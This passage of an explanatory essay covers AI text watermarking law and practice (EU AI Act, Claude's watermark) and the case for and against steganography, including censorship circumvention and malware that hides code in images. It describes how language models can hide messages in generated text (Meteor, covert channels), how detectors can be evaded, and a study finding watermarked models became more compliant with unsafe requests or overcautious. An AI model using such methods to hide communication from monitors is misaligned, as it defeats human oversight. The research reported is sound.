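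*STAMP Your Content* (2025), by Saksham Rastogi and colleagues, does not rely on repetition. The owner asks a language model for several rewordings of each document, each watermarked with a different key, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. The published version should then be more predictable to a model trained on it than the private versions are. By pooling the evidence from many items, the test detected four collections of exam-style questions that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. The method suits test questions better than poems, because a poet is unlikely to want a machine to reword the work before publication.

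All these tests need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. They also prove only that a text was in the training data, and a court would still have to decide whether its use was lawful.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and to make sure people can detect that the content is artificial. In guidelines published two weeks before these duties took effect, the European Commission (2026) makes clear that a mark nobody can check is not enough. The purpose of marking is to help people recognise content that AI has generated or altered, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation" (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated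 content*, 2026). According to the guidelines, rights holders should also benefit.

The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. In the guidelines, effective means that it lets people tell machine-made content from other content, and reliable means that it is accurate in normal conditions. A robust solution still works after editing or a deliberate attack, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems. According to IPTC, no existing technique has all four qualities.

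The duty has large gaps, most of them deliberate. Source code is exempt, including comments that form part of it. A company need not mark single words, image captions, a model's intermediate reasoning, or messages between AI agents that no person will see. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, so an AI posing as a customer in an undercover police operation can write unmarked text. Most of these exemptions follow from the aim of protecting people from deception, since material such as an unmarked configuration file is unlikely to deceive anyone.

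The dates changed shortly before the duties began, when an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The grace period for systems already on the market, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes, ended on 2 December, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

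### The Code of Practice

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in June 2026. Companies that choose another method must convince national authorities that it is adequate, and the European Commission presents this as a reason to sign. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the provider list, but the Act applies to companies that serve the EU whether they sign or not.

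The Code also requires both signed metadata and a watermark for text in a PDF or Word file, since such files can hold metadata. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and the drafters accepted that this mark may be less reliable than in very long text, even above the threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Companies may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these can't replace the required marks.

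The European Commission's Code lists the kinds of damage that companies must consider when they test their marks, including compression, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, but it sets no minimum score for passing. Until common benchmarks exist, each company tests its system by its own methods, although the authorities can review the results. A company's signature on the Code is therefore evidence that it marks its output, but only weak evidence that the marks will survive such damage.

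To check an unfamiliar text, a reader would currently have to try one company's detector after another. The signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can set up a shared detector, adopt a standard way of passing queries to the right company, or label the content with a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use. A signpost would be convenient for readers, but anyone who wants to remove the mark could also use it to learn which system they have to defeat.

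### How Anthropic implemented it

Anthropic's new models have watermarked their text since August 2026, and the company has since extended the mark to most of its older ones. The mark also appears in text obtained through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* points out that users see no label and cannot turn the mark off. Images and some other files from Claude carry signed metadata in the C2PA format instead.

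Coverage is still incomplete. According to an Anthropic list that includes models up to Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, four older models have only one of the three kinds of marking it tracks (text in Anthropic's own products, text through cloud partners, and signed files). The text watermark in Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. This is predictable because the watermark is encoded in those random choices.

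Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark proves little. It shows that Claude probably handled the text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited someone else's draft. Nor does it establish who owns the text or who is legally responsible for it. If the detector finds no mark, the text may still come from another company's model, from a Claude model without marking, or from Claude by way of a thorough rewrite. The headline of a United Nations University commentary, *Provenance, Not Proof*, sums this up. A mark can support a suspicion that a flood of product reviews came from a machine, but a teacher cannot treat one as proof that a student cheated.

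### Labelling law in China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, encourage watermarks without requiring them. Providers must add a visible label where AI content might mislead the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a content number. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, or supply tools that help others do so.

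California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duty. As enacted, it covers images, video and audio but not text, although CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggests that Claude's text watermark may also help meet the Californian law. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure containing the names of the company and the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free detector. A company that licenses its model to others must require them by contract to keep the marking function. From January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that meets recognised standards.

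Article 50(2) does not forbid users from removing a mark. Signatories of the Code must have terms of use that ban the deliberate removal of signed metadata, and they may not market tools for defeating the marks, but these commitments do not bind non-signatories. CREATe reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has already released a tool that is supposed to remove the watermark from Claude's text. In China, supplying such a tool for malicious use would be illegal. Such a ban may deter companies more than individuals, since anyone can privately ask another model that does not watermark its output to rewrite a text.

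### Does the mark change the text or the model's behaviour?

The best evidence against many users' worry that a watermark makes a model write worse comes from SynthID-Text, the method that Anthropic adapted. Google DeepMind compared ratings from Gemini users and also ran a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. In its own tests, Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

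In September 2026 Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI applications, claimed that watermarking changes how a model behaves. User ratings might not reveal such a change, because readers may give an answer a thumbs-up without noticing that the model should have refused to write it. One plausible mechanism is that, with a fixed key, even a well-designed watermark can push the answer to a particular prompt in a particular direction. If the first words of an answer decide whether the model helps or refuses, a small push there could change which it does.

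*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), an independent study by Apurv Verma, NhatHai Phan and Shubhendu Trivedi, makes the general worry credible. It tested favoured word lists and a version of Aaronson's method on four models trained to be helpful and safe. Some marked models became more willing to help with unsafe requests, and others became too cautious. The researchers could repair the damage by generating two to four marked answers and letting a separate model choose the best. But they did not test the tournament method that Claude uses, so their results do not show that Claude's behaviour has changed.

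A convincing test of Lasso's claim would run the same model on thousands of prompts, with and without the watermark and under many keys. It would also need to compare unmarked runs with each other, because a model that picks words at random often gives different answers to the same question. Only a difference beyond that ordinary variation would count against the watermark. Anthropic could run such a test more easily than anyone else and let outsiders check it. For now, there is good evidence that the mark leaves the quality of the prose intact, but little evidence about how it affects refusals and other behaviour.

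### Human writing with a machine's mark

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a text may carry Claude's mark even if a person wrote it and used Claude only to proofread, format or translate it. The author could then be accused of passing off machine writing as original work.

Proofreading by a marked model is unlikely to get a person's own essay flagged as AI output. Suppose for simplicity that the mark uses the favoured word lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and that about 80% of a marked model's tokens are on the list, compared with 50% by chance. If the model changed 30 tokens in a 1,000-token essay, it would add about nine favoured tokens to the expected 500. That count typically varies by 16 by chance, so the test statistic would rise by only about 0.6, far below the usual threshold of 4. The model would have to choose roughly 210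 of the 1,000 tokens to reach that threshold. Claude's mark uses a different calculation, but its evidence also comes only from words that Claude chooses.

If the model translated the same essay instead, it would choose every word, so the essay would score about 19. The final EU guidelines exempt translations from marking, along with grammar correction and light polishing, which Faegre Drinker (2026) describes as a widening of the draft rules. Summaries and substantial paraphrases still need a mark. Anthropic marks translations despite the exemption, so a novelist who writes in Polish and has Claude translate the book into English will publish a marked book.

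Defenders of marking can answer that the mark records how the text was produced and carries no penalty by itself. The Act's separate duty to label published text openly applies only to matters of public interest, and not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This answer is fair as a matter of law, but employers, publishers and universities can still draw harsher conclusions, so a detector's report should say that Claude "processed" the text, not that it "wrote" it.

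### Who can use the detectors

Public detectors exist for some media but not others. Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker to look for the signed note in a file from Claude and, since November 2025, ask Google's Gemini app whether an image carries Google's watermark. Claude's text detector is still in private preview, limited to approved groups and businesses that have to check their own output.

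The Code allows restricted access to detectors for free-form text because a weak or misleading result could do harm in untrained hands, though this seems to defeat the purpose of a law meant to protect everyone who encounters AI content. Approved groups must get free access, and the restriction must end once more reliable methods become standard. SDMI's experience gives another reason for caution. With an open detector, someone could change a few words, check the result and repeat until the mark disappeared. Companies can limit the number of checks, but that also limits honest users. A mark that anyone can verify with a public key, like the one Fairoze, Garg and colleagues designed, removes the dependence on the company but gives an attacker unlimited checks.

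An open detector would also raise a privacy problem, since a person checking a confidential letter may have to upload it to the company that sells the model. The Code requires signatories to delete the text immediately after the check and to use it for nothing else. It encourages them to build detectors that need only a scrambled summary of the text or that run on the user's device.

### Marks that identify people

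The most serious objection is that a mark meant to show machine origin could come to identify the person using the machine. Colour laser printers set the precedent, as many print a grid of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible to the naked eye, on every page. Xerox developed such a system in the 1980s, partly to reassure governments worried about forged banknotes, but the public learned little about it until 2004. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots of one Xerox series and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

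In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret US intelligence report that Reality Winner, a government contractor, had printed and mailed to the site. Outsiders found the printer's tracking dots in the scan and decoded the printer's serial number and the minute of printing. The dots may not have identified Winner. According to the FBI, an internal check showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed the site from a work computer. But the dots alone could have exposed a more careful source.

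EU rules try to prevent AI marks from identifying people. The Commission's guidelines state that marking concerns the artificial origin of content, "not on who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator for marking. Anthropic says that neither its mark nor the key reveals anything about the user. In China the hidden label carries a content number, and separate rules require providers of AI generation services to verify their users' identities. If a provider keeps records that connect the number to an account, the label can be used to identify a person. California's unique identifier could in principle be used in the same way, although the law forbids the public detector from revealing personal data.

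These protections are legal rather than technical, since a watermark can hold an account number and a user cannot tell whether it does. EU authorities are better able to check, because signatories have promised to give them documentation and access to their marking systems on a reasoned request. Printer owners had no such inspection to rely on during the two decades when the dots went largely unnoticed.

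## The case for hidden messages as a defence against censorship

Encryption does not hide the existence of a message, so a censor can block the connection or question the person using it. Developers of circumvention tools and digital-rights advocates therefore want people in repressive countries to be able to hide that they are communicating secretly.

### How China blocked traffic for looking random

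Most encrypted web traffic uses TLS, the standard protocol for secure websites. A TLS connection begins with a partly readable handshake, in which the browser and the website agree on how to encrypt the rest. Censors learned to recognise circumvention tools by oddities in their handshakes, so the designers of tools such as Shadowsocks and obfs4 dropped the readable handshake and encrypted every byte. They hoped that traffic with no recognisable features would be hard to block.

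On 6 November 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users in China reported that such tools had stopped working. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out why by sending test data between computers in China and the United States. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, had begun to block connections because they looked random. It let a connection through if the first packet of data met any of these conditions:

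- Its bytes contained, on average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones among their eight bits. Random data averages 4.
- Its first six bytes were printable characters, such as letters and digits.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It had more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- It began like TLS or HTTP, the ordinary web protocols.

The firewall treated all other connections as suspect. It cut about 26% of them, and only those to certain data centres where people commonly rent servers, then blocked the user from the same port on that server for three minutes. When Wu and colleagues applied the rules to 1.7 billion connections at an American university, 0.6% counted as suspect, though most of these probably did not involve circumvention tools. At that rate, if one connection in a thousand used such a tool, the firewall would block about six ordinary connections for every one that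 used it. This may be why it cut only some of the suspect connections.

Getting past the filter was easy once developers knew the rules. Some tools only had to start each connection with six printable characters. Tools with millions of users began adopting such fixes in January 2022, and the fixes still worked in February 2023. According to later slides by Wu and colleagues, the blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, two days after the annual session of China's parliament ended.

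By then the firewall had turned to other protocols. It began blocking TLS-based tools in October 2022. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues found in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* that since April 2024 it has also decrypted the opening packets of QUIC, a newer web protocol, to block connections to particular sites. Anyone who sees those packets can compute their key, but doing so for a whole country takes so much computing power that even moderate traffic makes the blocking less effective.

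China's censors have blocked traffic merely because it looked encrypted, though they have also tried to limit the damage to ordinary traffic. A harsher censor might block everything it cannot read. Iran had repeatedly blocked all encrypted traffic by 2013, and on 20 August 2025 China's Great Firewall cut all connections to the standard port for secure websites for about 74 minutes, for reasons outsiders do not know.

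### Why imitating a permitted program tends to fail

Some circumvention tools make forbidden traffic look like traffic from a program the censor allows. In the early 2010s, SkypeMorph disguised traffic as Skype video calls, StegoTorus imitated Skype and web browsing, and CensorSpoofer imitated internet telephone calls. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov tested these tools in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013) and found that even someone who controlled a single Wi-Fi access point could recognise the disguised traffic, often from one session.

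SkypeMorph reproduced the sizes of Skype's video packets but omitted the separate control connection that accompanies every real call. StegoTorus's fake web server did not behave like any known web server. Adding the missing parts does not help much, because the parts of a real program react to each other. If a censor drops some packets from a real call, the control connection reports the loss and the sound quality adjusts. A convincing imitation would have to reproduce all such reactions, including the bugs of one particular version of the software, while the censor needs to find only a few mistakes.

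Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the real program and hiding the traffic inside it, for example in the encrypted audio of a Skype call. Kadianakis (2013), a developer of the anonymity network Tor, reached the same conclusion on a Tor mailing list and suggested using a real browser at one end and a real web server at the other. The traffic may still be detectable if the program differs slightly from the popular version. Makers of filtering equipment recognised one such tool, meek, by its opening TLS message.

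The six-character trick in China was a crude imitation, and it worked for over a year. Such an imitation can fool a censor who checks millions of connections but only a few features of each. The objection is that the imitation is safe only as long as the censor doesn't look closely.

Ordinary writing avoids many of these problems. An email or a forum post has no control connection or error messages to imitate, and a government that blocked all readable text would shut down the internet for everyone. Earlier designers lacked a way to produce such text with a message hidden inside it.

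### How Meteor hides a message

In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) used a language model to write the text. Their system refines the word-choice method described earlier and works for any set of probabilities. Alice and Bob first agree on a secret key, a public model and a starting text, and the censor may know everything except the key.

Suppose a language model is completing a sentence, and the software picks the next word using a random four-bit number from 0000 to 1111. Each word gets a range of these 16 numbers proportional in size to its probability.

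| Word | Probability | Range | What the range reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 4/16 | 0000 to 0011 | starts with 00 |
| overcast | 6/16 | 0100 to 1001 | nothing |
| dull | 2/16 | 1010 to 1011 | starts with 101 |
| cloudy | 4/16 | 1100 to 1111 | starts with 11 |

The next four bits of Alice's message are 0110. Her software uses the key to generate a random-looking mask, say 1100, and flips the message bits wherever the mask has a 1. The result, 1010, falls in the range for "dull", so "dull" is the next word.

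Bob's software runs the same model on the same text and gets the same table. It looks up "dull" and finds that Alice's number started with 101. It then undoes the first three bits of the mask, 110, and recovers 011, the first three bits of the message. Alice's software tracks which bits Bob has received, so it moves on to the fourth bit.

If the number had fallen in the range for "overcast", Bob would have learned nothing, because some numbers in that range start with 0 and others with 1. Alice would then send the same bits again at the next word, with a new mask. She needs a new mask because four of the six numbers for "overcast" start with 0, so if she reused the old one, her next number would start with 0 two-thirds of the time. A censor with the same model could eventually notice this bias, and Kaptchuk and colleagues point out that an earlier method had this flaw. With a new mask each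 time, every number looks random to anyone without the key, and Meteor's security proof relies on this.

In this example Meteor sends an average of 1.375 bits per word, although the entropy is 1.91 bits. Reordering the words can raise the average without changing how likely each word is. If "grey" and "cloudy" come first, followed by "overcast" and then "dull", the range for "overcast" is 1000 to 1101. All those numbers start with 1, and the average rises to 1.75 bits.

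### Speed and capacity, then and now

Kaptchuk and colleagues tested Meteor with GPT-2, a small, very old model. Loading the model, then hiding and recovering a 160-byte message, about the length of a text message, took 18 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card and 82 seconds on a laptop. The resulting text was about 330 English words, twelve times as long as the message, and held 3.09 bits per token. Reordering raised this to 4.11 bits. In a separate test on a simulated iPhone X, hiding a message took nearly eight minutes and recovering it took almost as long.

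The text was fluent but made no sense. After an opening about the asteroid that struck Mexico, GPT-2 wrote that "the Pliocene Earth has lost about seven times as much vegetation" as the Jurassic. Newer models write far better, but their next word is often nearly certain, which leaves less room for a message. In Meteor, a word with a probability above one half always has a range that crosses the midpoint, so it carries none of the message. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) identifies this as a serious weakness with modern models.

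Later designers tried to recover the wasted capacity. Discop uses several shifted copies of the model's distribution, and Shimmer collects entropy that Meteor would throw away, according to *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026). Speed is no longer much of an obstacle on a good computer. SparSamp, a 2025 method, hid up to 755 bits a second with GPT-2 in its developers' tests, which is fast enough to hide Meteor's test message in under two seconds.

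Capacity still depends heavily on the model and its settings. *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its method splits the candidate words into two groups of nearly equal total probability, uses a message bit to choose one, and repeats this on the chosen group until no nearly equal split is possible. Requiring more equal splits makes the hidden message harder to detect but leaves room for fewer bits.

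In texts of 1,000 tokens, Gaure and colleagues could hide about 0.9 bits per token with Llama and 2.8 with GPT-2 without much risk of detection by their statistical test. In an earlier version of the study, Gaure and colleagues (2024) report that about 40% of Llama's tokens had no alternative. At 0.9 bits per token, an uncompressed message of 100 characters needs about 890 tokens, or some 670 English words. Yan and Murawaki hid more than three bits per token with a Llama model of the same size, so the prompt and settings partly explain Gaure and colleagues' low figure for Llama.

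The test assumed a censor who knows the exact model and settings, which few real censors would. But the risk grows with the amount of text. Over a million tokens, traces of the method remained even at 0.46 bits per token. A person who sends one message is much safer than one who uses the same method every day for years. A method that preserves the model's probabilities exactly avoids this problem.

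### Leaving messages on public platforms

An email shows who wrote to whom even if the message inside is hidden, but a public post does not show who it is meant for, because anyone might read it. Bauer, Howes and colleagues (2021), in *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms*, built a system that hides messages in posts written by GPT-2. It uses a site such as Twitter as a dead drop, a place where a spy leaves a package for someone else to collect. The platform does not have to cooperate or even know about it.

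Hiding a message in social media posts creates problems that a private email does not have. A post may be too short for the message, so the system splits it across several posts. Bob also has to find Alice's posts among millions of others. To help him, Alice can include an agreed hashtag, and the system adds a hidden marker that Bob can check after processing only a few tokens. A rare hashtag would also help the censor find the posts, while a common one would leave Bob with too many to check.

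Bauer and colleagues also questioned the usual standard of security, because a proof like Meteor's offers little protection on a platform full of human writing, where the censor can look for machine-written posts. So they trained detectors on real posts and hidden messages. Even the best detector, which used knowledge of how they had adapted GPT-2, flagged many normal posts. If one post in a thousand carries a message, a detector that catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about eleven false alarms for every hit.

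This protects users only if the censor cares about false alarms. A platform that has to ban every flagged account would care, but the police could use the same list to decide whose phone to search. Posting often in public also gives the detector more chances to find something. Bauer and colleagues found that users were hard to identify if they made up less than 1% of the platform's users and also posted plenty of ordinary messages, or spread the hidden ones over several accounts.

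### Tools in actual use

In their 2021 slides on *METEOR*, Kaptchuk and colleagues noted that nobody had deployed steganography of this kind for realistic text. The tools people rely on disguise network traffic instead. Tor calls its interchangeable disguises *pluggable transports*. One of them, obfs4, makes traffic look random and was among the targets of China's blocking in 2021. Snowflake, part of the standard Tor Browser since 2021, sends traffic through volunteers' browsers using the same technology as video calls. WebTunnel, which Tor launched in 2024, wraps traffic in an ordinary secure connection to a web server.

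These tools follow the advice to use real protocols, but they still need constant repair. In December 2021 Russian filters recognised Snowflake by a small detail in how it set up a connection, and its developers had to remove that detail. Repairs like this and the six-character fix in China have so far helped far more people get around censorship than hidden messages in generated text have. The argument for continuing research on hidden messages is that it prepares for a censor who stops tolerating encryption.

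The Guardian's news app contains a different kind of hidden channel, based on a system called CoverDrop. University of Cambridge researchers presented a prototype in 2022. According to the university, news organisations had told the researchers that whistleblowers often made first contact through insecure or difficult channels. The Guardian first deployed its version in April 2025 and launched it publicly in June.

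*CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes how CoverDrop hides sources' messages to journalists in the ordinary traffic of the Guardian's app. Every copy of the app regularly sends the newspaper a small encrypted message, which is a dummy unless the user has written to a journalist. The app holds a real message until the next dummy is due, then sends it instead. All messages have the same length, so someone watching the network cannot tell real ones from dummies. A server in the Guardian's building removes the dummies, shuffles the real messages and puts them in a digital dead drop. Each journalist's software downloads the whole drop and tries to decrypt every message, but succeeds only with those addressed to that journalist.

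CoverDrop also leaves little evidence on the phone. The app creates an encrypted storage file of fixed size for every user and updates its timestamp each time the app opens, so the file does not show whether the user has contacted a journalist. CoverDrop therefore does not need to be secret, and the more readers install the app, the better it hides the few who are sources. The Guardian's app had a million daily users in September 2025.

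The Guardian's messaging system has drawbacks. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips*, reports delays of up to an hour between messages, so journalists usually switch to another channel once they have established trust. A source cannot send documents and has to trust the newspaper. Spyware that records the screen defeats the protection. The Guardian is happy with the tips it has received but will not give examples for fear of exposing sources, so outsiders cannot check how well the system works. As of March 2026, no other newsroom was known to have adopted it, although the code is free.

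Many newsrooms also use SecureDrop, which accepts documents but requires a source to install Tor's software. Tobitt notes that installing it could itself arouse suspicion. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) describes work on a new protocol that encrypts messages from source to journalist, but the protocol does not use every reader as cover.

### Human rights and the law

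Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information regardless of frontiers. In 2015 David Kaye, the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the Human Rights Council that people need encryption and anonymity to exercise this right online. States may restrict these tools only under a clear law, for a legitimate purpose such as national security, and to the extent necessary. Kaye concluded that blanket bans fail this test. In 2022 the UN human rights office also urged governments not to ban or criminalise encryption.

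Advocates of steganography argue that if a state punishes private communication it has no right to ban, people are entitled to conceal that they are communicating privately. The European Court of Human Rights considered a related issue in *Engels v. Russia* (2020), which concerned a website that explained how to get around internet filters. A Russian court had declared the information illegal because it could help people reach extremist material. The European court found that the ban violated freedom of expression and compared it to restricting photocopiers because someone might copy extremist texts.

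Governments reply that the same Covenant lets them restrict speech to protect national security, public order, health, morals and the rights of others, and that such rules are useless if anyone can evade them in secret. Democracies also block content. The EU banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July. Since July 2025, Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Many people responded by downloading virtual private networks (VPNs), which send traffic through a server elsewhere and can make a user appear to be abroad. An advocate who considers all evasion of content rules legitimate would have to defend a 12-year-old who gets around an age check.

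Some countries restrict the tools themselves:

- Russia has banned information that promotes circumvention tools since March 2024. Since September 2025, it has also fined people who deliberately search for material on its extremist list, and courts can treat the use of a VPN as an aggravating factor in a crime.
- China requires international internet traffic to pass through state-approved channels and can fine people who use others. In 2017 a court sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN access without a licence.
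- Myanmar's cybersecurity law of 2025 threatens up to six months in prison for anyone who provides a VPN without permission.

Such laws apply regardless of what the user reads or writes. A Russian who uses a VPN to read a foreign newspaper needs the same instructions as one who uses it to find terrorist propaganda, and a ban on the instructions affects both. Britain enforces its age checks against websites but leaves VPNs legal for adults, which shows that a state can have content rules without banning the tools. The human-rights case is stronger against bans on tools than against content rules in general. It is strongest where people cannot challenge a rule in an independent court. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so its citizens cannot rely on it.

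### What hidden text leaves exposed

People who already know each other can agree on Meteor's key, model and starting text in person, but a whistleblower can't do this with a journalist they have never met. Kaptchuk and colleagues considered public-key methods, which need no shared secret, and found them far too inefficient for whole messages, though they could be used to send a short key. Both computers must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, because small rounding differences between two kinds of chip can shift a range and garble the rest of the message. Christ and Gunn's method avoids some of these problems, but only for long texts.

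Hidden text does not conceal who is talking to whom. If a dissident exchanges odd emails with a known opposition figure every night, the police can become suspicious without finding a hidden message. Kaye's report gives the same warning about encryption, which protects a message's content but not data such as the sender's internet address. Public posts break the direct connection between sender and receiver, but the platform's operator still knows which account wrote a post and may know who looked at it. In China, platforms must verify users' real identities. CoverDrop handles this problem better than Meteor because all the app's users contact the same newspaper, but a government can block the app or treat anyone who has it as a suspect.

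Labelling laws add another difficulty. China requires people who post AI-written text to declare it, so a sender who complies shows the censor which posts to examine, while a sender who does not comply breaks the rule even if nobody finds the message. The software is also evidence, because a language model and a steganography program on a seized phone are hard to explain. CoverDrop, by contrast, comes with an ordinary news app.

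A user whose VPN fails often just loses the connection, but one whose steganography fails may not find out until the police arrive, and the hidden message suggests deliberate concealment. A censor can also store posts and examine them again years later with a better detector. Frequent key changes help protect the content of old messages. In CoverDrop, for example, journalists' software creates new messaging keys every day and deletes the old ones after two weeks. But if hiding a message is itself treated as a crime, detecting the message can be enough to put its sender in prison, even if nobody can read it.

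## The case for treating hidden messages as a threat

A hospital that inspects the traffic leaving its network is a warden, as a censor is, and may even buy the same equipment. But the hospital is trying to stop thieves from taking medical records, and few people would want it to fail. Security agencies and the specialists who defend company networks view hidden messages as the hospital does.

The main worry is that investigators cannot act on what they do not notice. An investigation usually starts with something odd, such as an unfamiliar program or a large encrypted upload in the middle of the night. If the same data leaves in a batch of holiday photographs, nothing looks odd enough to investigate. An uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph stores about 36 million values, three for each pixel, and the last bit of each value can carry hidden data. One photograph can therefore hold 4.5 megabytes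 of stolen documents.

### Malware that takes its code from pictures

Malware often arrives in stages. A small program called a loader gets onto the victim's computer first, then fetches the code that does the damage. Stegoloader, which researchers at Dell SecureWorks described in 2015, spread through tools for pirating software. Its loader downloaded a normal-looking picture from a legitimate website, collected the last binary digits of the pixels' colours and decrypted them. It then ran the resulting code directly in memory, so antivirus software that scans files on the disk could examine only the loader.

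Images can also carry commands and stolen data. The spies behind Shady RAT, a campaign revealed in 2011, hid commands for infected computers in images on web pages. The Duqu malware, which collected information about industrial control systems, sent stolen data out together with a small JPEG so that the transfer resembled an ordinary image upload.

Attackers have also hidden instructions and code in text. In 2017 the security company ESET examined a malicious browser extension from Turla, an espionage group that the US government links to Russia's security service. The extension read the comments under a photograph on Britney Spears's Instagram account. One comment looked like a clumsy fan message, but invisible characters marked the letters of a web address where the extension would find its next instructions. The address had received only 17 visits, so this may have been a trial run. GlassWorm,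 a larger attack that Koi Security reported in October 2025, spread through extensions for code editors. It hid its code in characters that the editors do not display, so a programmer who reviewed the file saw blank space.

Such hiding is more effective on a trusted website. In 2022 Symantec reported that a group it calls Witchetty had hidden a backdoor in an old Windows logo and stored the picture on GitHub. The targets included two Middle Eastern governments and an African stock exchange. A company can easily block an unknown server, but not GitHub if its programmers need it.

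Ordinary criminals also use steganography. In April 2024 the Russian security company Positive Technologies attributed more than 320 attacks to a group known as TA558, which hid code in images and text files to install common spyware. In November 2025 the American company Huntress described web pages that imitate a Windows update and tell visitors to paste in a command. The command starts a chain of programs that extracts password-stealing software from the pixels of an image.

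All these attacks were real, but some barely concealed their data. Duqu attached its data to a picture, and anyone who examined the file's contents would have seen that the file was too long. Such a picture is also harmless without a loader, so blocking the loader stops the attack. Many of TA558's attacks relied on an Office flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2017.

The loader also has to contain the method for extracting the hidden code, and usually the key. An analyst who captures the loader can therefore extract the code from the pictures, which helps explain why malware is the best-documented misuse of steganography. Two people who keep their key to themselves leave no loader to capture, so malware cases are weak evidence of how often people exchange hidden messages.

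Europol's cybercrime centre helped found the Criminal Use of Information Hiding initiative in June 2016, with universities and companies. The initiative has more than 90 members from 30 countries, who share reports of new techniques, train police officers and support investigations. It has linked hidden data to industrial espionage, card fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. This suggests that many kinds of criminals have tried steganography, but it does not show how many use it.

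### Cases that reached the courts

In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people who had been working in the United States for Russia's foreign intelligence service, most of them under false identities. According to the FBI's complaint, some of them exchanged messages with Moscow by hiding text in pictures on public websites, using a program that was not commercially available. Scientific American notes that the spies in New York also used invisible ink.

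The FBI found the messages by secretly searching a home in New Jersey in 2005, not by screening pictures. Its agents copied password-protected disks and photographed a piece of paper with a 27-character password. The password opened the program, which the FBI used to read the messages hidden in the pictures. All ten defendants pleaded guilty within two weeks to conspiring to act as unregistered foreign agents, so no trial tested the evidence about the pictures. The United States exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia.

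In May 2011 police in Berlin found memory cards in the underwear of Maqsood Lodin, a 22-year-old Austrian who had recently returned from Pakistan. After weeks of work, investigators extracted more than 100 al-Qaeda documents from a pornographic video. A Berlin court convicted him of membership in a foreign terrorist organisation.

The clearest trade-secret case concerns General Electric's turbines. In July 2018 Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at the company's power business in New York State, hid company files in a picture of a sunset and emailed it to a private account. GE was already monitoring Zheng's computer because its security staff had noticed hundreds of files encrypted with a program the company did not use. In 2022 a jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and the court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

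Without those encrypted files, the sunset image might have left the building unnoticed. In all three cases, investigators already had a suspect or the suspect's storage device before they found anything hidden. The cases prove that spies, terrorists and dishonest employees use steganography, but they cannot show how many others did so without attracting suspicion in some other way.

### The search of two million images

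One way around this problem is to examine many pictures without suspecting anyone in particular. In February 2001 *USA Today* reported that terrorists were hiding messages in images on the internet, and *Wired News* said this happened on eBay and Amazon. Neither offered evidence that a reader could check. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, tested the claim by downloading more than two million pictures from eBay auctions.

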